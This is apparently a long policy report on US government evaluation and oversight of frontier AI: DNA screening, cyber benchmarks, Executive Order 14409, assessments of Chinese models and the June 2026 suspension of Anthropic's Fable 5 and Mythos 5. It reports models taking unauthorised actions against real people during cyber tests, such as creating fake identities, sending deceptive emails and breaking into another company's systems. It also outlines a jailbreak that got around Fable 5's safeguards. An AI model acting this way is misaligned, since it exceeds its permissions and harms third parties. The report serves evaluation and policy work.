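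Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, was fairly optimistic. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, she said that the "physical creation of these threats remains hard", which gives the authorities several chances to stop an attacker. The study focused on chemical and biological risks because AI was more advanced in those fields. The Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological risks.

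The office found that AI companies took different approaches to safety and that not all of them had access to experts on these weapons. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists the office's main proposals. The government would write standard test questions and define which answers are unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who passed background checks or held clearances would get training on the threats. People who reported a danger would have some protection from prosecution. The most sensitive biological and chemical data would stay out of public databases that AI developers use for training.

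The data proposal fits the National Academies' finding that data drive new abilities. It would have to be narrow, because medical researchers use many of the same databases. None of the proposals was binding, and Callahan did not ask for new legal powers.

### The classified tests and the treaty problem

NSM-25's programme of classified biological and chemical tests had two parts, a roadmap and an Energy Department pilot project. Both were due by July 2025, more than ten months before Trump replaced the memorandum, but there is no public sign that the agencies finished either.

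Anyone who revives that programme will face doubts about its legality that NNSA does not. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, so other countries expect its laboratories to study them. But President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing them. The treaty allows defensive research, so whether an experiment is legal can depend on its purpose, and the treaty has no inspectors to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but they cannot examine a classified AI test.

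Around 2000, a Pentagon agency used equipment that anyone could buy to build a small plant for producing bacteria. It wanted to learn whether the government would notice if terrorists did the same. The plant produced only harmless bacteria. When The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001, officials called it defensive, but some arms control experts thought it came too close to what the Biological Weapons Convention bans.

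A written test of an AI model is unlikely to break the treaty, because it produces text rather than a pathogen. Training a model to be as good as possible at weapons work, or having staff try its advice in a laboratory, is harder to defend. Both could reveal real dangers, but a foreign government might see them as the start of a weapons programme. Classification makes this worse, because the US government cannot show outsiders the evidence that would reassure them.

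Biden had told the agencies to guard against this misunderstanding. The most practical safeguard is to use harmless substitutes, as both laboratory studies did. The results might not be the same with dangerous material, but that uncertainty is worth accepting. The agencies could also write down the defensive purpose before each test and have lawyers and scientists from outside the programme review it. They could mention the programme, without its questions or results, in the annual declarations that treaty members exchange. Putting a health agency in charge of the laboratory work would help, because foreign governments might be more suspicious of a nuclear weapons laboratory.

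### Screening DNA orders

Homeland Security's report also recommended guarding the point where a digital design becomes a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order can do this by checking what customers request and who they are. These checks work whichever AI model a customer has used, including an open-weight model without safeguards.

Federal policy on synthetic DNA screening has changed twice in three years. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the first version. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect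 in October 2027.

The new policy also covers federally funded researchers, but adds independent checks and penalties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Suppliers need certification, and NIST will test their screening software rather than rely on their assurances that it works. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

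The reports of suspicious orders, some of which will go directly to the FBI, could also improve threat assessment by adding possible evidence of intent to what laboratory trials show about capability. Most of these orders will probably have innocent explanations, so investigators will need other evidence before they act.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both houses have bipartisan screening bills, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them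 into one law that covers every supplier.

Screening everyone is better than relying on AI developers alone, and manufacturers support it, which suggests that the cost is manageable. AI models would still need testing, though. NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening software does not recognise, so the software will need regular tests against new designs. The policy does not impose any duties on developers of AI design tools. A separate White House policy from July 2026 restricts certain high-risk experiments, even when the design came from a computer, but does not restrict most purely computational research.

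*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the journal *Science*, says that scientists cautiously welcomed the screening policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, since these help against natural epidemics too. Endy worried most about NIST, which must write the standards and test the software in less than a year and does not yet know whether it will get the money.

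## Testing AI models for hacking ability and assessing foreign models

A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because the whole attack happens on computers. An evaluator can give the model a real program with a real flaw, on a closed network, and see whether it gets in. Biological tests can require a harmless substitute or eight weeks of watching beginners in a laboratory. Federal agencies have also made more progress on testing in this field than in the others. A presidential order requires a classified test of hacking ability, and the Commerce Department's AI center has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models.

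### What a cyber evaluation measures

A cyberattack usually involves finding a flaw in software, exploiting it to gain control of a program or its data, and moving through a network to whatever the attacker wants. A model may be good at one of these steps and poor at another, so evaluators test each step separately.

Short puzzles test a model's basic hacking skills. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model must break into a small program and retrieve hidden text that proves it succeeded. The Commerce AI center built its CTF-Archive benchmark from 285 difficult challenges, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from nontechnical work to expert challenges.

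Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests only exploitation. Evaluators give the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. There are 16 possible milestones, and the score is the share of the available ones that the model reaches. Since the evaluators supply the flaws, a high score does not show that the model could have found them.

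A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But the network has no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a path through it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore treats a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, poorly defended companies once someone has given it access to the network. A completed run is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a well-guarded bank.

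### Tools, time and money

Evaluators have to give the model software to run commands and read the results, and decide when it should stop. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, or in messages. The center allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench flaw and the equivalent of a million tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge. The limit on The Last Ones was 100 million tokens.

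These limits can change the result a great deal. Lyptus Research measured models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can manage. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget.

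An attacker with enough money can also partly make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten. If those are the true success rates and the attempts are independent, Kimi K3 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the closed model has a 91% chance in two. If each attempt costs $500, a success costs an average of $5,000 with Kimi K3 and about $710 with the closed model.

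Ten attempts are too few for precise figures, though. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.25% to 45%, or a cost per success from roughly $1,100 to $200,000. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found a cost near the bottom of that range: the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each.

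Cyber tests can also cause harm. During UK AISI's evaluations in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. In a separate incident, a contractor's configuration error gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems.

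Cutting the test network off from the internet would prevent most such accidents but would make the test less realistic. UK AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring.

### How Executive Order 14409 came about

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Mythos Preview worried Trump's technology advisers and sped up the push for federal oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

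The government was not ready to use Mythos Preview for defence. In late April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI center had access to the model, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not (Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026)). The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic over wider access.

By May the White House was drafting an order on voluntary testing of AI models before release, with a role for the NSA. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already arguing over who should evaluate the models. The White House abandoned that draft, and Trump signed a smaller order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

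### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, as the Federal Register printed it, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create two things. The three agencies had to consult several White House officials and NIST.

The first was a classified benchmark for hacking ability, with a threshold. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as a model that passes this threshold. The NSA's director determines which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. The wording is loose enough to let the NSA's director make the final decision on both the threshold and the models that pass it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake, because the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes using outside assessors.

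Developers learn the results of the benchmark only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government can choose together. These partners are meant to include organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

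The government's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does, though many summaries describe this as 30 days before release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May. The government's 30 days would start on 30 January, and defenders would have another two months after 1 March before the public got the model. If the developer instead released it to everyone at once, the 30 days would be the only warning.

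The order's other sections explain the label's purpose. Trump told CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed. Early testing is more useful if defenders can then use the same model to repair their systems.

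The end of section 3 specifies that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. But this limit does not affect the government's powers outside section 3. For example, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in an export control dispute with Anthropic, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

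Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, argues that the scheme is only half voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that a company can refuse only the later request for access. He is right about the label, although the order attaches no penalty to it. The NSA also cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the company cooperates. Pressure from customers and competitors may matter more than the label. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, taking part could become the standard for judging a company's care.

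### The August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House announced on 3 August that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. But a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" the details "to everyone".

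The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also lists Microsoft. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Meta's agreement was a change from June, when the White House was still pressing it to submit models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

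The public details of the framework come from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would also reduce the danger from a company using a powerful model internally before anyone has checked it.

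Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

The framework excludes open-weight models. On the day the White House told developers this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that open-source AI was "vital" and that he wanted the world to adopt American versions (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The exclusion spares smaller developers some trouble, although some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. American developers of open-weight models might have volunteered, though Chinese developers probably would not have.

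The framework has critics with opposite aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, says a rulebook that only the companies can read will not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge.

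Little is known about how the framework works in practice. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers. Defense One notes that he did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could also mean that the NSA uses the models for its own work. The agency was already trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments.

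### Published evaluations of Chinese models

The Commerce AI center has been much more open about foreign models. It published its first evaluation, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 under its second name, CAISI. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings, but the center published two more evaluations of Chinese models in July.

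| Model | Evaluation | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks, but better than earlier open-weight models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks |
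| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, but well below the best US models |

The evaluations also cover security, censorship and popularity. The first one found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than American ones, meaning that an attacker could more easily get them to follow instructions hidden in an email or document. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found that its answers were heavily censored in Chinese but only lightly in English. In its first month, the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period after its own release. Agencies need usage figures as well, because a capable model that few people use may be a less urgent concern than a weaker one that many companies have installed.

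The report on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the most detailed.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive (hardest set) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not available | About 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

These scores also show that which models a threshold covers depends heavily on the benchmark officials choose. Under a hypothetical cut-off of 50% on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would be a covered frontier model. A cut-off of 60% on CTF-Archive would also cover GPT-5.5. Nobody outside the government knows which tests the NSA uses or how it combines them.

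GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when the center asked it to build attacks as a technical task without stating a bad purpose.

The center tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on 20. On The Last Ones, it got to step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 11 but behind the leading American models at 28.5.

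Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The evaluation came out on 23 July, which shows that testers can sometimes examine a foreign open-weight model before anyone can download it. In this case, they had to leave out some tests because of how the model was hosted.

### Turning scores into months

To compare models that took different tests, the center uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The probability that the model completes the task is

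1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to about 76% if ability is 200 points higher than difficulty, and to about 91% if it is 400 points higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The center can then find which earlier American model had the same ability and count the months between the two releases.

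Giving each model a single number is convenient, but it relies on the assumption that one ability explains all the results. A single number would poorly describe a model that is good at puzzles but bad at long intrusions. The estimate for Kimi K3 is also less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### How sound the comparisons are

Critics can easily object that the center could choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. DeepSeek's own report on V4 showed the model roughly level with the best American models, while the center found it behind on several tests that DeepSeek had left out. The center says it committed to its set of tests before seeing any results. This answers the charge that it picked tests afterwards, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests it keeps private.

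Private tests do have the advantage that developers cannot train their models on them. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. But on a software test the center wrote and never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

On 27 July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It is separate from the NSA's classified benchmark. NIST has long tested face-recognition software on photographs that developers never see. If the new platform works in a similar way, companies could get comparable scores without being able to train for the test.

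Another reason for caution is that the center belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and its evaluations keep finding American models ahead. The findings are more credible because the center has done joint work with UK AISI and because researchers outside the US government have also found open-weight models several months behind.

When testing ability, the center switched off the outer filters on American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. It left in place the refusals trained into every model. This is a reasonable way to compare the models, but someone misusing GLM-5.2 can train the refusals away, so the published score may understate what the model could do for that person.

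Scores also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the center's report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. The center had reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. Even with that check, a difference of a few points between two models in separate reports means little.

Finally, models given the same token limit can cost different amounts to run. In 2025 one American model was 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. By 2026 DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar ability. An attacker on a fixed budget could make more attempts with a cheaper model, so it would help to also compare models at equal cost.

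### Intelligence on foreign AI

The center can test only models it can access, which are usually released ones. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for finding out about the rest. It requires the intelligence agencies to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten US security, the US economy or US competitiveness. This covers everything from chips and data centres to finished models, as well as how foreign governments use and regulate AI. The secretary of state must prepare a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

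Trump set no deadline for this work and requested no particular report. The work would be useful for learning what benchmarks cannot show, such as whether a foreign company has a stronger model it has not released, or whether its government is using one to attack American networks. The memorandum does not explain how these findings should reach the Commerce AI center, although a warning about an unreleased model would help the center's testers prepare.

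### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The low and high ends of the 2026 estimate come from different kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Import AI (2026) says is 4.3 months older. On cyber ranges, which test long intrusions, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is about seven months older. Open-weight models may take longer to catch up on long intrusions because a model has to get many steps right in a row.

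A newer estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI that compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of cyber tests. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched June's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures, though neither model completed the hardest range.

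The gap in general ability is shorter. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 |
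| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | About 5, counting to the release of the weights |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |

For now, four to seven months is a sensible planning range for an agency preparing for cyberattacks. Planning around the general figure would make the agency rush, and planning around the longest cyber figure could make it late.

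### How much warning the gap provides

UK AISI describes the gap as advance notice. How useful the notice is depends on how long an agency needs to prepare and how soon its testers get access to the closed model.

Suppose an agency's testers need one month to recognise the danger a model poses, and the agency then needs six months to help hospitals replace vulnerable software. If the testers get the model a month before its release, the agency can start helping hospitals on release day instead of a month later.

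| Months behind | Warning with early access | Result | Warning without early access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 2 months late | 3 months | 3 months late |
| 6.5 | 6.5 months | Half a month to spare | 5.5 months | Half a month late |
| 10 (the longest gap in 2025) | 10 months | 4 months to spare | 9 months | 3 months to spare |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the agency would be ready in time only with early access. At the short end of UK AISI's range, even early access would not be enough, and the agency would have to shorten the work, perhaps by arranging contracts and listing the vulnerable software in advance, or start before any model has the dangerous ability.

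An agency that starts early has to rely on a forecast. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. If the best closed model can now complete ten-hour tasks and the agency is worried about 40-hour ones, closed models would reach that level in two doublings, or about 11 months. If open-weight models trail by four months, they would reach it in about 15 months, which leaves plenty of time for a six-month programme. The trend could easily speed up or slow down, so the agency should check it against each new model.

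The gap does not protect against an attacker who does not need an open-weight model. A foreign government may have a better model of its own or steal one, and a criminal may get around a closed model's safeguards on the day the model is released.

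## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Officials need more than a test score to decide what to do. Someone has to use the score to judge the danger, state how sure they are, and send that judgement to an official who can act on it. The intelligence agencies have written rules for making such judgements, and AI testers could use them too.

### Stating how likely and how sure

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all of them had agreed to the wording.

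Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, gives such words numerical meanings.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, an analyst who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. If a stranger tosses a coin the analyst has never examined, 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence in it is low. The directive tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers easily mix them up.

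Analysts must also describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and name developments that would change their judgement.

AI testers use similar words less strictly. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. On the intelligence scale, that would leave a 20–45% chance that another model was better. A number beside the word would show whether CAISI meant that. Its charts also need careful reading because the error bars on individual test scores show one standard error, while those on overall ability show 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same uncertainty.

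### A weak summary and a sound one

Suppose a company lends an agency an unreleased model. Testers give the model access to one computer on a simulated hospital network and see whether it can reach the patient records. It succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts with its safeguards off and in none of 20 with them on. The best model already on sale succeeds in 2 of 20.

A weak summary might read:

> The new model is three times as good at hacking hospitals as anything on the market. It is high risk, but its safeguards are fully effective.

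A sound one is longer:

> The new model is very likely better than the best model on sale at reaching patient records from inside a hospital network. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for the best model on sale. If the models were equally good, a gap this large in the new model's favour would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Confidence in this judgement is low because the testers used one simulated network, with no staff defending it, and one set of software tools, which may have suited the new model. Testing with a second set of tools would help to show whether they did. With safeguards on, the new model failed all 20 attempts, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. The test did not cover how an attacker would get into the network or whether anyone plans to try.

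The weak summary has the right ratio, but the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54% for the new model and from 1% to 32% for the old one. Calling the model "high risk" also mixes what the testers measured with things they did not, such as how many attackers there are and how well real hospitals are defended.

The sound summary also helps an official decide what to do next. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, testing each model 100 times would detect the difference more than 95% of the time. The extra 160 attempts would cost $80,000 at $500 each, which is a small amount if the result will decide whether hospitals across the country need to replace software urgently.

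### What the government can do with a finding

| Action | Power behind it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback to the developer | Voluntary testing agreements | The developer can ignore it |
| Warning to infrastructure operators | CISA's authority to share information and advice | CISA generally cannot make private operators act |
| Order to civilian agencies to fix a flaw | A 2014 law on federal information security | Does not cover companies or military and intelligence networks |
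| Refusal to buy a product | Procurement law, including supply-chain risk designations | Applies only to government purchases and contracts |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Aimed at foreign access, not at Americans' use |
| Request to delay or withdraw a model | None | The company has to agree |

The right action depends on what the testers found. If a safeguard has a gap, only the developer can close it, so telling the developer privately is fastest. If a model can find flaws in software that hospitals use, the testers should warn the software's makers and the hospitals, because fixing the software also protects the hospitals against other models.

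Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, relies mostly on milder actions, such as CISA's orders to civilian agencies and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service notes that warnings need to be timely and specific enough to act on, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

Export controls are the only power in the table that can legally force a developer to restrict a commercial model. Trump's administration used them ten days after he signed the order.

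### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

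An official told Axios that after the government learned of the method, it tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when that failed. The official said the other company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, but Anthropic says the report was about Fable 5. The difference matters because almost anyone could use Fable 5, while only approved organisations had Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security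 concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

What the government had assessed by then is only partly known. The Commerce AI center appears to have tested the model days before the suspension, but the results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle for influence among White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

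The legal basis is also uncertain, because the department never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act as the most likely authority. Under export rules, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop chip equipment from reaching certain buyers in China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Anthropic letter was the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

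On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood that the letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and asked what evidence there was of that danger. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice legally required before controlling an emerging technology.

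On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce AI center tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

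Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

### Whether the evidence justified the suspension

A sound assessment would have compared the jailbroken model with the models attackers already had. Anthropic made that comparison afterwards and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

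If that is right, the Amazon finding gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has published no evidence of its own. The center's favourable view of the safeguards gives some support to the company's account, but the company itself reported that view. Officials may have had classified evidence of a larger danger.

An official told Axios that another reason for the suspension was that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences. That could justify a delay even if the jailbreak was minor, because Mythos 5 is extremely good at hacking. But the government could have raised this concern about the model's ability before the release, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not resolve it.

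Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works for American criminals as well as foreign ones, and the order cut off foreign users who wanted the model for defence. In the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to their purpose, because allied governments were supposed to be using the models to protect themselves. The controls stopped American misuse only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

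Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

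A common scale would give officials a better basis for acting than a verbal report, although companies should not be the only ones scoring their own products.

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). No law appears to have required this, but OpenAI's agreement was not entirely voluntary, because it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request.

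In his letter lifting the controls, quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Executive Order 14409 had expressly avoided creating an approval process, but in practice the administration had run one for 18 days without published rules.

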